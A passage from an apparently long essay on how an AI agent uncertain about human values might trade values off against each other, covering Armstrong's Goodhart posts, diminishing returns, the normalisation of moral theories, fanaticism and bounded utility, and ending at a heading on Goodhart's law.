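Armstrong's earlier post, *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, applies diminishing returns to a much larger problem. There are 1,005 variables that people might care about, which all start at zero and can only go up. The agent knows that people care about five of them and about exactly 100 of the other 1,000, but it doesn't know which 100. It has a budget of 1,000, and spending b on a variable raises it to √b. Each possible set of 100 variables is in effect a candidate, and all candidates have the same weight.

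An agent that considers only the five known variables spends 200 on each, which raises them to about 14, and leaves everything else at zero. Armstrong tested whether an agent would do better by also considering the uncertain variables. To make the problem harder, he made some of the uncertain variables "stiff", meaning that raising them to a given level takes 40 times as many resources. He varied the number of stiff variables from 1 to 99, so that people always care about at least one uncertain variable that isn't stiff.

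The results depend on how the variables that matter combine. Armstrong first defined value as their mean and then as their minimum. The table, recalculated from his description, shows the best policy for each definition when 50 variables are stiff.

| | Value is the mean | Value is the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Level of each known variable | 8.3 | 0.58 |
| Level of each ordinary uncertain variable | 0.83 | 0.58 |
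| Level of each stiff variable | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Expected mean of the 105 that matter | 1.15 | 0.58 |

If value is the mean, an agent that takes account of the uncertain variables achieves an expected mean of 1.15, compared with 0.67 for one that ignores them. But each uncertain variable has only a one-in-ten chance of mattering, and with square-root returns the agent allocates resources in proportion to the square of that chance. So it gives a known variable 100 times as much as an ordinary uncertain one, and gives the stiff ones almost nothing. Neglecting the stiff variables hardly affects the score. As their number rises from 1 to 99, the expected mean falls only from about 1.17 to 1.13. Armstrong thought this was a poor result, because the stiff variables very probably include something people care about.

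If value is the minimum, a high level of one variable can't make up for a low level of another, so the agent brings everything up to the same level. The expected mean is half as high, but the stiff variables are at 28 times their former level. The agent is still maximising a weighted average, but under each candidate the world is only as good as the most neglected thing that matters in it. Armstrong thought this was much closer to how we would want the agent to behave, and noted that a softer version of the minimum would also work and allow less cautious trade-offs.

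Even with the minimum, Armstrong found that when only a few variables were stiff, the agent spent most of its budget on the others, in effect betting that people cared about none of the stiff ones. With 40 stiff variables, there is a nearly 99% chance that people care about at least one, and the agent stopped betting. Whether it bets also depends on how much more of the budget stiff variables need. If they need only 40 times as much to reach a given level, the agent should raise even a single one to the same level as the rest. Armstrong's result fits a multiple of about 1,600, which is what we get if stiffness divides a variable's level by 40 instead of multiplying the budget it needs by 40. With that multiple, the common level in the last column would be 0.11.

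The stiff variables do much better in the last column because, under each candidate, a low level of anything that matters now counts as a failure of the whole. Diminishing returns in the variables themselves don't explain the difference, since every variable has square-root returns under both definitions.

### Linear, necessary and disastrous variables

Armstrong returned to the subject in 2021. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, he divided the variables that people might care about into three classes:

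- Roughly linear variables add value in proportion to their level, and more of one can make up for less of another.
- Necessary variables, such as the existence of conscious minds, must stay above zero or the linear variables are worth nothing.
- Variables that are disastrous if negative, such as those that measure suffering, carry a penalty that grows exponentially as they fall.

For a candidate that specifies which variables are in each class, the utility is

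U = (sum of the linear variables) × N − Σ e^(−d)

where N is 1 if every necessary variable is above zero and 0 otherwise, and the last sum covers each variable d that is disastrous if negative. A variable can be in more than one class. Happiness might be roughly linear in ordinary life and disastrous below some critical level.

The agent then averages over all the ways of choosing which variables matter. If a variable has a 10% chance of being necessary, letting it fall to zero reduces the expected value of the linear part by 10%, so the agent will let it fall if doing so raises the linear variables by more than 11.1%. The trade-off rate gives the same threshold for the total loss of any candidate with a weight of 0.1. Calling a variable necessary therefore protects it completely only if the agent is certain that it is.

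The exponential penalty protects much better. If a variable falls to −10, the penalty is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If there is only a 10% chance that the variable matters, the expected penalty is about 2,200, which is still very large. Being wrong about that chance by a factor of ten changes the expected penalty as much as moving the variable by 2.3 units.

Armstrong concluded that designers can be imprecise about how many variables in each class matter, because errors in these numbers only multiply parts of the utility function by a constant. That is plausible for disastrous variables but less so for necessary ones, because the expected utility lost by sacrificing a necessary variable is roughly proportional to the chance that it matters.

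He thought that putting a variable in the wrong class was much more dangerous. If the designers fail to list conscious minds as necessary, the agent may eliminate them to increase something else, which would reduce the true value of the linear part to zero. If they treat suffering as linear, the agent counts a fall to −10 as a loss of 10 when the true loss is about 22,000. Leaving a variable out altogether is also dangerous. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses a proof that maximising a measure of value pushes whatever the measure omits to the lowest possible level.

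### Armstrong's conditions

In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong lists four conditions under which he thinks we shouldn't be too afraid of maximising the average:

1. The agent maximises the weighted average of the candidates, not just the most probable one.
2. The correct utility function is among the candidates, and the learning process doesn't give it an unduly low weight.
3. The candidates are on a common scale, so that the agent doesn't favour one simply because it is easy to score highly on.
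4. If the correct utility function has diminishing returns, the agent's version of it has them too.

He thought the second condition was the hardest to satisfy. If some conditions fail, he expected less damage when the Pareto frontier is rounded and the candidates can gain from compromise. The fourth condition, which provides most of the protection described so far, requires the designers to know whether values have diminishing returns and to describe them accurately.

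### Do human values have diminishing returns?

Armstrong argued that a universe with twice as much friendship but no fun is not as good as one that has both, and that a universe without people or anything like them is a failure, not just a zero on a linear scale. He also expected that if two small changes to the world cancel out, making both a million times larger would usually make the world much worse.

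Diminishing returns seem right for many of the things people want for themselves, but it is less clear that they apply to morality. Many utilitarians think a second happy planet is worth exactly as much as the first, which means their values are linear. The agent may therefore also be uncertain about whether returns diminish, and a candidate with linear returns may well be correct.

Mixing a candidate that has diminishing returns with a linear one can produce strange results. Suppose the agent has 100 units of water to divide between towns and wildlife. Under the towns' candidate (weight 0.9), utility is the logarithm of the towns' water. Under the wildlife's candidate (weight 0.1), it is the amount of water the wildlife gets. When the towns have x units, one more unit for them adds about 0.9/x to expected value, while one more for the wildlife always adds 0.1. These are equal when x is 9,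 so the towns get 9 units and the wildlife gets 91, despite its candidate's weight of only 0.1. With 1,000 units of water, the towns would still get only 9.

A reader raised this problem in the comments on *When Goodharting is optimal*, writing that the exact shape of the returns may be difficult to learn and that averaging over several possible shapes will probably favour those that diminish slowly. Armstrong replied that the agent should rescale those candidates. But if we rescale the wildlife's candidate so that all the water together is worth 1, the slope of its utility becomes so low that the towns get everything, which replaces one extreme result with another.

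Diminishing returns also determine how much an agent loses by sharing. Commenting on an earlier post, *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong, 2019), Wei Dai objected that an AI that never resolves its uncertainty might waste an astronomical amount of resources on things people turn out not to value. Armstrong replied that this waste could be acceptable as a way to avoid a worse failure, especially if human values have diminishing returns, as he thought they do. Suppose an agent divides everything equally among ten candidates and one of them is correct. The agent loses 90% of the possible value if utility is linear, but 68% if utility is the square root of resources, because the correct candidate still gets 32% of its maximum.

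### Getting the curve right

Even if human values do have diminishing returns, the agent acts on the utility curve its designers gave it. Suppose utility is really logarithmic for both the towns and the wildlife, but the designers use square roots. The wildlife then gets 1.2% of the water instead of 10%, even though the designers included the right candidates with the right weights and knew that returns diminish.

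Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove a more general result. They assume that training makes an AI care about every attribute that people care about, and prefer more of each, but may leave it trading them off at the wrong rates. If any point on the Pareto frontier is terrible by human standards, some AI that fits this description will prefer that point to all others. Their example is an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. On a fixed budget, it could buy the cheapest ingredients, serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. The proof shows that such an AI could exist, but not how likely training is to produce one.

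Current training methods often don't include diminishing returns. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) argues that the usual weighted sum of objectives treats values as linear and always lets more of one make up for less of another. Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested an alternative on a small language model, Gemma 2B, which they trained to be both helpful and harmless. The ordinary version added the helpfulness and harmlessness scores together. In the new version, they doubled the penalty for harmlessness scores below a threshold and applied a logarithm to scores above it, so that making a safe answer even safer earned little. A larger model compared the two versions' answers and judged the new version's less harmful in 75% of the comparisons that weren't ties, and more helpful in 52%.

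The diminishing returns had only a small effect. When the researchers removed the logarithm but kept the larger penalty, the results barely changed. When they kept the logarithm but removed the larger penalty, the model became much less helpful because it often avoided answering. This is evidence from one small model with two objectives, but it suggests that the shape of the curve at low scores matters more than how quickly it flattens at high ones, as the comparison of the square root and the logarithm would lead us to expect.

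The designers in this experiment chose the curve because it produced better behaviour. Similarly, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes robots that increase people's power to achieve their goals, and requires diminishing returns to each person's power so that a robot doesn't concentrate power in a few hands. A curve chosen this way can protect minorities even if nobody's values really have diminishing returns. But the designers have then decided how to share, so they can't justify the curve by saying that the agent is simply maximising expected value.

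### Directly opposed candidates

Diminishing returns help when candidates compete for the same resources but value different things. They don't help when one candidate's gain is exactly another's loss. Suppose the towns' candidate has a utility of √x, where x is again the towns' share of the water, and a rival objects to the towns' prosperity itself, so that its utility is 1 − √x. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is

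0.9√x + 0.1(1 − √x) = 0.1 + 0.8√x

This is highest at x = 1, where the rival gets its worst possible result. The square root doesn't change that, and no other curve would, because the rival's utility falls by exactly as much as the towns' rises. The agent subtracts the lower weight from the higher and does whatever the more probable candidate favours, even if the weights are 50.1% and 49.9%.

Real candidates can come close to this. Armstrong's example pairs a candidate that values happy lives with one that represents negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters. Adding people may make the world better under the first and worse under the second, since nearly every life contains some suffering. Replying to a reader worried about limited resources, Armstrong said that competition for resources can leave everyone better off, as it does in most of the economy, and that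 the real problem was antagonistic preferences like these. He thought this was especially serious if some possible futures are worse than extinction under some candidates.

Candidates with opposing preferences don't always conflict this sharply. If one favours a warm house and another a cold one, but both rate the extremes very low, maximising the average selects a temperature in between. This requires each candidate's losses to grow faster as the temperature moves further from its ideal, which may not be true of the candidates that matter most.

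The 2018 budget model avoids the problem because all its variables can only go up, and more of each is never bad. Armstrong noted this limitation at the end of *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, where he asked what an agent should do about a variable that people might want to be either high or low. If the two possibilities are equally likely and exactly opposed, they cancel out in the average, leaving the agent indifferent to the variable itself. It will then set the variable to whatever level helps most with everything else.

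## Who sets the scale, and can one extreme candidate take over?

Every calculation so far has assumed that the candidates share a scale. Suppose the designers of the reservoir agent multiply all the utilities by 100 on the account on which wild animals matter. Flooding the valley still scores 0 on that account, but leaving it alone scores 5,000 instead of 50. This doesn't change how the account ranks any option or gamble, but it raises the weighted average for leaving the valley alone from 50 to 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 545. The average for flooding stays at 50.4, so the agent no longer floods the valley.

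The designers could have had the same effect by multiplying the account's weight by 100 instead. That raises it from 0.1 to 10 and the total of all the weights to 10.9. Dividing every weight by 10.9, so that they sum to 1 again, gives the account a weight of about 0.92. Its trade-off rate, measured in the original points, falls from 9 to 0.09.

A trade-off rate is therefore undefined until someone sets the scales. Two people who agree that wild animals have a one-in-ten chance of mattering can still disagree about the valley, because one thinks much more is at stake if the animals matter. Armstrong listed a common scale among his conditions for trusting the average, but philosophers disagree about whether one exists.

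### Can moral theories be compared at all?

Greaves and Ord's *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* shows how arbitrary it can look to compare amounts of value across axiologies, which are theories of which states of the world are better than others. On the total view, a population's value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and on the average view it is the average. Suppose population A has 4 people with an average wellbeing of 50, and population B has 16 people with an average of 25. B is better by 200 on the total view (400 against 200), and A is better by 25 on the average view. Someone who gives each view a weight of one half might conclude that B is better. But if we multiply the average view's numbers by a million, A comes out far ahead, and neither view rules out this rescaling.

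MacAskill and colleagues show that using something two theories agree about as a common unit can fail, even for theories as similar as utilitarianism and prioritarianism. Both hold that saving two identical people is twice as good as saving one, so we might treat saving one person as equally valuable under both. But the exchange rate between the theories then depends on which person we choose. Suppose a drug gives people nine more years, and the prioritarian measures the value of a life by the square root of its length. If the patient is 16, the drug is worth 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. If the patient is 64, the drug is still worth 9 to the utilitarian but only √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54 to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals nearly 17 utilitarian ones.

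Brian Hedden objects that even natural comparisons can have absurd results. Suppose we count one unit of total wellbeing as equal to one unit of average wellbeing, and a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness. Maximising expected value then favours the policy unless we consider the average view more than about 12 billion times as likely as the total view.

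These examples show that some comparisons fail, but others seem easy. MacAskill and colleagues describe two versions of utilitarianism that agree about humans and differ only over whether animals count. It would be strange to deny that a human life has the same value under both. We also understand what it means for James to think extramarital sex is a minor wrong and Jane to think it is an abomination, which is a comparison between two moral views.

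They propose that theories share a universal scale, which measures the strength of moral reasons independently of any one theory. For any theory, there is another that ranks options the same way but has k times as much at stake, which they call an amplification. On this proposal, the designers who multiplied the animals' utilities by 100 replaced one moral view with a different one. The shared scale makes the comparison meaningful, but the designers still don't know which version to use. They have to spread the view's weight over its amplifications, and Greaves and Ord note that if subjectivism is right, a wide range of ways to do this would be equally rational.

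Amplified versions of a theory can also make the expected value infinite. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 1/2 to the ordinary version of a theory, 1/4 to a version with twice the stakes, 1/8 to a version with four times the stakes, and so on. Each version adds the same amount to the expected value, so the sum is infinite. The agent avoids this only if its weights fall faster than the stakes rise. Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, argues more broadly that, on very minimal definitions of a moral theory, expected choiceworthiness is undefined and any rule for choosing under moral uncertainty will have pathological results.

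In 2020, Jennifer Rose Carr proposed that an agent avoid comparing theories by spreading its credence over normative hypotheses that do not amount to whole theories. *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*, a reply to Carr, argues that her method is workable but that the agent must still justify comparisons of value, because this problem is not specific to theories.

For example, suppose the agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses: that a deer's death is as bad as a person's, and that it is a hundredth as bad. If we count a person's death as 1 under both, a deer's death averages 0.505, so saving two deer is better than saving one person. If we count a deer's death as 1 under both, a person's death averages 50.5, so it takes 51 deer to outweigh one person. The agent has the same beliefs in both cases, but the value of a deer relative to a person changes by a factor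 of about 25.

### Normalising by range and by variance

If the theories do not determine the scale, the designers can use a formula. The simplest, proposed by the philosopher Ted Lockhart, normalises by range. It treats every candidate's best option as equally good and every candidate's worst as equally bad, usually by setting them to 1 and 0. The guarantee for candidates with more than half the weight used this scale. Lockhart compared it to an election in which every vote counts the same however strongly the voters feel.

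Andrew Sepielli and Amartya Sen objected that this choice is arbitrary because we could just as well equalise the gap between the best option and the average one. MacAskill and colleagues agree with Lockhart that candidates we can't compare should have "equal say" for equal weight, but they argue that normalising by range doesn't achieve this. They would equalise the variance (the average squared distance of a candidate's scores from their mean) by dividing each candidate's scores by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

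Their case for variance draws on results by the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt and includes a geometric argument. With two options, we can plot each candidate as a point whose coordinates are its scores for them. A candidate that scores both options equally lies on the diagonal and has no influence on the choice, and a candidate's influence grows with its distance from the diagonal. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the candidate's scores, and the same holds in more dimensions when there are more options. Giving every candidate the same distance therefore means giving every candidate the same variance.

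The other argument uses voting power, the chance that one more vote decides an election. Suppose we don't yet know how the agent will divide its weight, and we move a tiny amount of weight to one candidate. On average, the agent's choices become better by that candidate's standards. Normalising by variance is the only method that makes this average improvement the same for every candidate, as long as we measure it on the same scale the agent uses to choose.

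Both arguments aim to give theories equal say, which is a poor aim when we know how the theories compare. Suppose a world contains 100 humans and 800 animals, and each animal is worth half as much as a human if animals count at all. The humans alone are worth 100 on either version of utilitarianism, and adding the animals raises the total to 500 on the version that counts them. Normalising by range shrinks that 500 to 100, which cuts the value of the humans from 100 to 20. A person who came to believe that animals matter would have to conclude that humans matter a fifth as much as she had thought. MacAskill and colleagues therefore recommend normalising by variance only when theories are incomparable.

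### One catastrophe in a hundred options

The choice between range and variance makes a large difference to a candidate that gives only a few options low scores. Suppose a candidate assigns 0 to one of 100 options, a catastrophe, and 1 to the rest. Its scores have a standard deviation of √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.0995. Dividing by this makes the gap between the catastrophe and the other options 1/0.0995, or about 10 units. A candidate that assigns 0 to 50 options and 1 to the other 50 has a standard deviation of 0.5, so its gap is only 2 units.

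If a candidate rates a fraction p of the options catastrophic and the rest equally good, its gap is 1/√(p(1 − p)). The last column of the table gives the weight above which this candidate can prevent a catastrophe no matter how much the others would gain from it, assuming the others all split the options evenly.

| Options the candidate rates catastrophic | Gap after normalising by range | Gap after normalising by variance | Weight needed to prevent a catastrophe (variance) |
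|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 | 1 | 10.05 | 0.17 |
| 10 of 100 | 1 | 3.33 | 0.38 |
| 50 of 100 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 99 of 100 | 1 | 10.05 | 0.17 |

Under range normalisation, the weight needed is one half in every row. Variance normalisation therefore gives good protection when a candidate rates one option very low and all the others equally. But if a candidate rates ten options as catastrophic, the penalty on each is only a third as large as it would be if there were just one. This is odd for a safety measure, because an option is no less disastrous when nine others are just as bad.

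MacAskill and colleagues criticise range using a different kind of case. Someone gives 1% credence to an absolutist theory, which sorts nearly all options into permitted and forbidden, and 99% to a version of utilitarianism whose scale runs from saving 10 billion lives to forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. A murderer is at the door, and she could save her family by lying. If we normalise by range across all possible options, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing 10 billion people to live in agony is on the utilitarian one. She must then tell the truth, even if she gives absolutism only 0.000001%. Normalising by variance greatly reduces the absolutist theory's influence because so many options are at the two ends of its scale.

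### Which options are on the list?

A normalised score depends on the whole list of options, including those nobody would choose. In the three-candidate version of the valley decision, the small dam averaged 63 on the shared scale from 0 to 100, and flooding averaged 61. The table shows the same scores normalised by range, first for the original three options and then with a fourth option added, which is to close the towns' existing waterworks.

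| Option | Only people now alive matter (0.5) | Future people matter too (0.3) | Wild animals matter as much as people (0.2) | Average with three options | Average with four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood the valley | 80 | 70 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.800 |
| Build a small dam | 70 | 60 | 50 | 0.71 | 0.806 |
| Leave it alone | 30 | 40 | 90 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Close the waterworks | 0 | 0 | 90 | – | 0.20 |

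Adding a fourth option switches the agent's choice from flooding the valley to building the small dam. The new option scores 0 for the first two candidates, which widens the range of their scores, so the 10 points lost on each by building the small dam count for less. The choice also switches when scores are normalised by variance. Whoever draws up the list of options can therefore change the result by adding one that the agent will never choose.

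Variance also depends on how finely we divide the options. MacAskill and colleagues give two theories that each have a variance of 54 over four options. If we split one option into two versions with no morally relevant difference, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, and the theories no longer have equal influence. They solve this by assigning each option a size. If an option is split in two, each version gets half its size, and the variance stays the same. However, somebody still has to choose the sizes.

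The designers could keep the scale the same from one decision to the next by normalising over every conceivable option instead of only the available ones, but nobody knows how to calculate a variance over such a set. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to use only the available options, and accept that removing an option nobody chose can change which option is chosen. A person facing a few alternatives might reasonably accept that too, but it is a more serious weakness in an agent that draws up its own list of options.

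### When the stakes count

On a shared scale without normalisation, the gap between the best and worst options can be far larger for one candidate than for its rivals, which can protect what that candidate values even when its weight is tiny. Suppose one candidate, with a weight of 0.001, values insects, and the valley has so many of them that flooding it scores a million points lower than leaving it alone. Every other candidate scores flooding 6 points higher. The expected loss from flooding is 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, and the expected gain is 0.999 × 6, or about 6, so the agent leaves the valley alone. If the scale were limited to 100 points, the first candidate could lower the average by at most 0.1, and the agent would flood the valley.

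Now suppose that cutting off the towns' water would turn the surrounding farmland back into marsh. This raises the score by a million points under the insects' candidate and lowers it by 100 points, the whole length of the scale, under every other candidate. The insects' candidate adds 1,000 points to the average and the others together subtract 99.9, so the agent cuts off the water even though it is 99.9% confident that the result is a disaster.

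Philosophers call it fanaticism when a very improbable candidate dominates the decision because its stakes are enormous. At a weight of 0.001 the trade-off rate is 999, so an agent maximising expected value will accept a loss of 100 points on every other candidate if the insects' candidate gains more than 99,900.

Infinite stakes make matters worse. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save lives by telling a lie. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. The expected value of lying is then minus infinity, however many lives it would save. But Doug should also have some tiny credence in a theory on which failing to save the lives is infinitely wrong, so not lying has an expected value of minus infinity too. If an option has some chance of being infinitely good and some chance of being infinitely bad, its expected value is undefined.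 A real person can't rule out such theories, so MacAskill and colleagues write that the problem "simply breaks MEC".

They suggest that part of the problem comes from the choice of scale. Doug assumed that the two theories agree about the value of saving a life, which makes the wrong of lying infinitely larger. He could instead give some weight to a version of utilitarianism that puts saving lives at the same infinite level as the absolutist's ban on lying. In their example, the stakes on that version are 99 times those on absolutism, so lying wins if that version has more than one ninety-ninth of absolutism's weight. This gives a sensible answer in Doug's case, but only by adding a second candidate with infinite stakes, and the choice then depends on those two candidates alone.

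### Growing populations

One theory can dominate even without infinities or eccentric beliefs, as Greaves and Ord show using respectable theories about population. Suppose we can add one person with a wellbeing of 10 to a population whose average is 50. On the total view, this is an improvement of 10, whatever the size of the population. On the average view, it is a loss that shrinks as the population grows. With 9 people already there, the average falls by 4 points. With 8 billion, it falls by about 0.000000005.

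The weighted average favours adding the person once the population is large enough, whatever scale we choose and however little weight we give the total view. Greaves and Ord find the same pattern for human extinction and for settling other planets. As the possible population grows, the total view's stakes grow without limit, while the stakes of opposing views approach a ceiling.

Their calculation for extinction compares the total view with a person-affecting view, on which only people who already exist matter, or only those who will exist whatever we do. Suppose humanity can expect to last another million years with 7 billion people per century, which gives 70 trillion future lives. Suppose also that the present generation could reduce the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 by giving up 0.1% of everyone's lifetime wellbeing. On the total view, the benefit is equivalent to 700 million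 lives and the cost to 7 million, so the net benefit is 99 times the cost. On the person-affecting view, only the cost matters. The average therefore favours the sacrifice if the total view has more than about 1% as much weight as the person-affecting one. For settling 100,000 planets, they calculate a ratio of 100 million to one.

These figures assume that a benefit to an existing person has the same value under both theories, which seems natural. Greaves and Ord report that if we normalise by range or variance instead, one theory can still overpower the others, but only under some versions of the method and in more complicated circumstances.

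The view that takes over can also be a critical-level view rather than the total view. On a critical-level view, adding a person makes the world better only if that person's wellbeing is above some level α, and the total view is the case where α is zero. Because the stakes grow with population on all of these views, they combine into a single critical-level view. A person who gives 40% probability to the total view and 10% to a critical level of α ranks options as if they gave 50% to a critical level of α/5. The combined view favours a larger population if future lives are likely to be above its critical level, but opposes one just as strongly if that level is high and future lives are likely to be mediocre.

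This may be a reasonable response to the stakes rather than a fault in the average. Greaves and Ord compare it to insuring a house, which people sensibly do even though the chance of a fire is well under 1%. They think no honest enquirer should give the total and critical-level views a credence much below 1%, since all the alternatives also have serious problems. By contrast, they think the view that setting cats on fire is extremely good deserves so little credence that it should never decide anything.

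But Greaves and Ord are less comfortable with another consequence, which involves the Repugnant Conclusion. This is the total view's implication that for any flourishing population, there is a better one made up of enormous numbers of people whose lives are barely worth living. An agent that takes the weighted average must accept something close to this, with lives barely above its combined critical level, however small the weight it gives the views that imply it. Greaves and Ord think this may justify changing the rule, but only for extreme cases that combine tiny probabilities with huge stakes. They also say it would not be unreasonable to reject the average altogether because of their results.

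### Attempts to prevent fanaticism

Defenders of MEC point out that fanaticism also arises outside moral uncertainty. In Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for your wallet. If you give his story any chance at all of being true, he can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. MacAskill and colleagues expect that whatever solves this problem will also solve the moral one. In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) examines the proposed solutions and doubts that they would also work for moral uncertainty.

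In Baker's test case, a moderate theory with a weight of 0.99999 scores two options 10 and 5, while a fanatical theory with a weight of 0.00001 scores them 5 and 1,000,000. Their weighted averages are about 10 and 15, so MEC chooses the second option, as the fanatical theory recommends.

One solution is to require every moral theory to have a bounded utility function, meaning that its scores stay between a fixed minimum and maximum. But on the total view, each extra happy person adds as much value as the last, without limit. The designers could replace that view with a bounded version, but they would then give no weight to a theory that many philosophers accept. Baker considers this the main problem with bounding the theories, because giving any weight to even one unbounded theory brings fanaticism back.

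The agent could instead leave the theories alone and bound its own response to them. Baker illustrates this with U(x) = 100 × tanh(x/100), a curve that is almost straight near zero and flattens towards 100 and −100. In the test case, the fanatical theory's million points become 100 and the averages become 9.97 and about 5, so the agent follows the moderate theory. The same curve also converts infinite stakes to 100.

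This works, but Baker gives a second case where the curve hides a difference that should matter. Under one theory, with a weight of 0.49, the first option is better by 100,000 points. Under another, with a weight of 0.51, the second option is better by 10,000. The first option seems clearly right, since the odds are nearly even and it has ten times as much at stake. But the curve turns both numbers into almost exactly 100, so the agent follows the slightly more probable theory. A different curve would fix this case but fail in the same way at higher stakes.

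Baker also argues that someone who takes uncertainty seriously should be unsure whether to use the curve. If they also average over decision rules, the unbounded rule dominates because far more is at stake under it, and fanaticism returns in the choice between rules. This objection is weaker than the one about hidden stakes, because it assumes that uncertainty between rules also calls for averaging. As Baker acknowledges, a defender could hold that one rule is correct and that no further rule governs people who doubt it.

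Risk weighting is another way to reduce the influence of unlikely theories. In Lara Buchak's version of expected utility, a cautious person starts from the worst outcome and multiplies each possible improvement by less than its probability, for example by the probability squared. In the test case, squaring turns a probability of 0.00001 into one in ten billion, so the agent follows the moderate theory. But a fanatical theory could still dominate if it had more than about 50 billion points at stake, because squaring only raises the stakes needed.

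Domination becomes impossible only if the agent treats all sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Baker objects that such an agent would regard a near-certain penny with a tiny chance of doom as a free penny. The cut-off would also leave unlikely candidates with no protection. If an agent ignored weights below 1%, it would destroy everything a candidate below that weight valued in exchange for any gain, however small.

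Under knowledge-first decision theory, people may ignore any possibility they know to be false, even if they give it some probability. That could justify ignoring the mugger, since most of us know he is lying. But Baker argues that we do not know that every moral theory with high stakes is false. Serious philosophers have defended absolute prohibitions and the view that our effects on the distant future matter most. Amplified theories are even harder to dismiss, because each agrees with the original theory about every case and differs only in how much is at stake. Someone who rejects a version with exactly 1,000 times the stakes could easily have made the same judgement about one with 999.9999 times the stakes, so their belief is too fragile to count as knowledge.

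Normalisation prevents fanaticism most directly, since no candidate can have more influence than its weight allows. Baker objects that it also prevents the agent from responding to real differences in stakes. Suppose someone gives equal weight to Peter Singer's view that we must give up a great deal to help the poor and to Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion that teaches people to take it easy. After normalisation, Dudeism's case for going bowling counts as much as Singer's case for saving lives. The objection is strongest when we think we can compare the theories, and MacAskill and colleagues advise against normalising in those cases.

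One could accept fanaticism and keep maximising the average. Baker thinks this would make research into theories with infinite stakes a top priority, and would lead moral philosophers to study comparative religion and mysticism. Baker concludes that MEC is considerably less plausible than rivals that are not fanatical, such as moral parliaments and My Favourite Theory. But My Favourite Theory avoids fanaticism by ignoring stakes entirely, so it protects an improbable candidate even less than the average does.

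### Recklessness, timidity or intransitivity

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2023), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, argue that every solution has an unpleasant consequence. Suppose an agent is certain to save one valley. It can swap this for a 99% chance of saving something a thousand times as valuable. It can keep making such swaps, each of which multiplies the prize by a thousand and cuts the chance of winning by 1% of its current level. Each swap looks good, but after 2,000 of them the agent has exchanged a certain benefit for about a one in 500 million chance of a far larger one.

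An agent that prefers every swap must, if its preferences are transitive, prefer the final gamble to the certain benefit. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness. An agent that refuses at some point in the chain is timid, because it gives up an arbitrarily large improvement in the prize to avoid a very slightly lower chance of winning. The only other option is to have intransitive preferences, which means preferring each gamble to the one before it but not preferring the last to the first.

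MEC is reckless if utilities are unbounded and timid if they are bounded. Suppose the maximum utility is 100 and the agent has a chance at a prize worth 99.5. Even the best possible prize, at 99% of that chance, is only as good as a prize worth 99 at the original chance. The agent therefore refuses the swap, however much larger the new prize is.

The choice matters for catastrophes as well as prizes. With a bound at −100, Baker's curve gives a loss of 300 points a utility of about −99.5 and a loss of 3 million points a utility of −100. Making the 300-point loss 10,000 times as large therefore lowers utility by only another half a point. MacAskill and colleagues note the related problem that, under bounded theories, the right choice can depend on how good or bad the past was. Under a candidate that counts all suffering in history, the world may already be so close to the lower bound that future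 suffering barely lowers utility.

### What a bound takes away

A bound low enough to stop an improbable candidate from dominating the others also limits how strongly that candidate can resist its own catastrophe. Suppose a candidate has a weight of w, and the largest difference any choice can make to its utility is B. Dividing B by the candidate's trade-off rate gives D, the change to each of the other candidates that exactly offsets it:

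D = wB/(1 − w)

This D is the largest loss that the candidate can force on each of the others in return for its greatest possible gain. It is also the largest gain to each of the others that the candidate can prevent when they would get it at the cost of its greatest possible loss. For a candidate with a weight of 0.01, the figures are:

| Largest possible change for the candidate (B) | Loss it can force on each of the others | Gain that pays for its worst catastrophe |
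|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| 9,900 | 100 | 100 |

The last two columns are always equal. Suppose the other candidates' scales run from 0 to 100. If this candidate's bound is 9,900, its worst catastrophe is avoided whatever the others would gain, but its preferences can also impose the worst possible outcome on all of them. If the bound is 100, its preferences can impose a loss of only about one point on each of the others, but a gain of little more than one point to each is then enough to outweigh the destruction of everything it values.

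The designers can't reliably separate the two by limiting a candidate's gains but not its losses, because what counts as a gain depends on the zero point, which is arbitrary. The insects' candidate could score the farmland at minus a million and the marsh at zero. Its utilities would then never rise above zero, so a limit on gains would have no effect, and the agent would still cut off the towns' water.

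## Why does the protection weaken as optimisation grows stronger?

The agents in the examples so far chose from a short list of options. A real agent has to find its own options, and a more capable one finds more of them. An agent's optimisation strength is the range of options it can find and carry out. Even if the candidates, the weights and the scale stay the same, a stronger agent may choose an option that scores lower under an unlikely candidate than the option a weaker agent would choose.

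Suppose ten candidates have equal weights, and a quick search finds nothing better than a compromise that scores 0.35 under each of them. A wider search then finds an option that scores 1 under nine candidates and −5 under the tenth. Its average is (9 × 1 − 5)/10 = 0.4, so the agent takes it. The agent had settled for the compromise only because the quick search missed this option. The score rises by 0.65 under each of the nine candidates, and at a trade-off rate of 9, that gain would outweigh any fall under the tenth that stopped short of −5.5.

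### Goodhart's law

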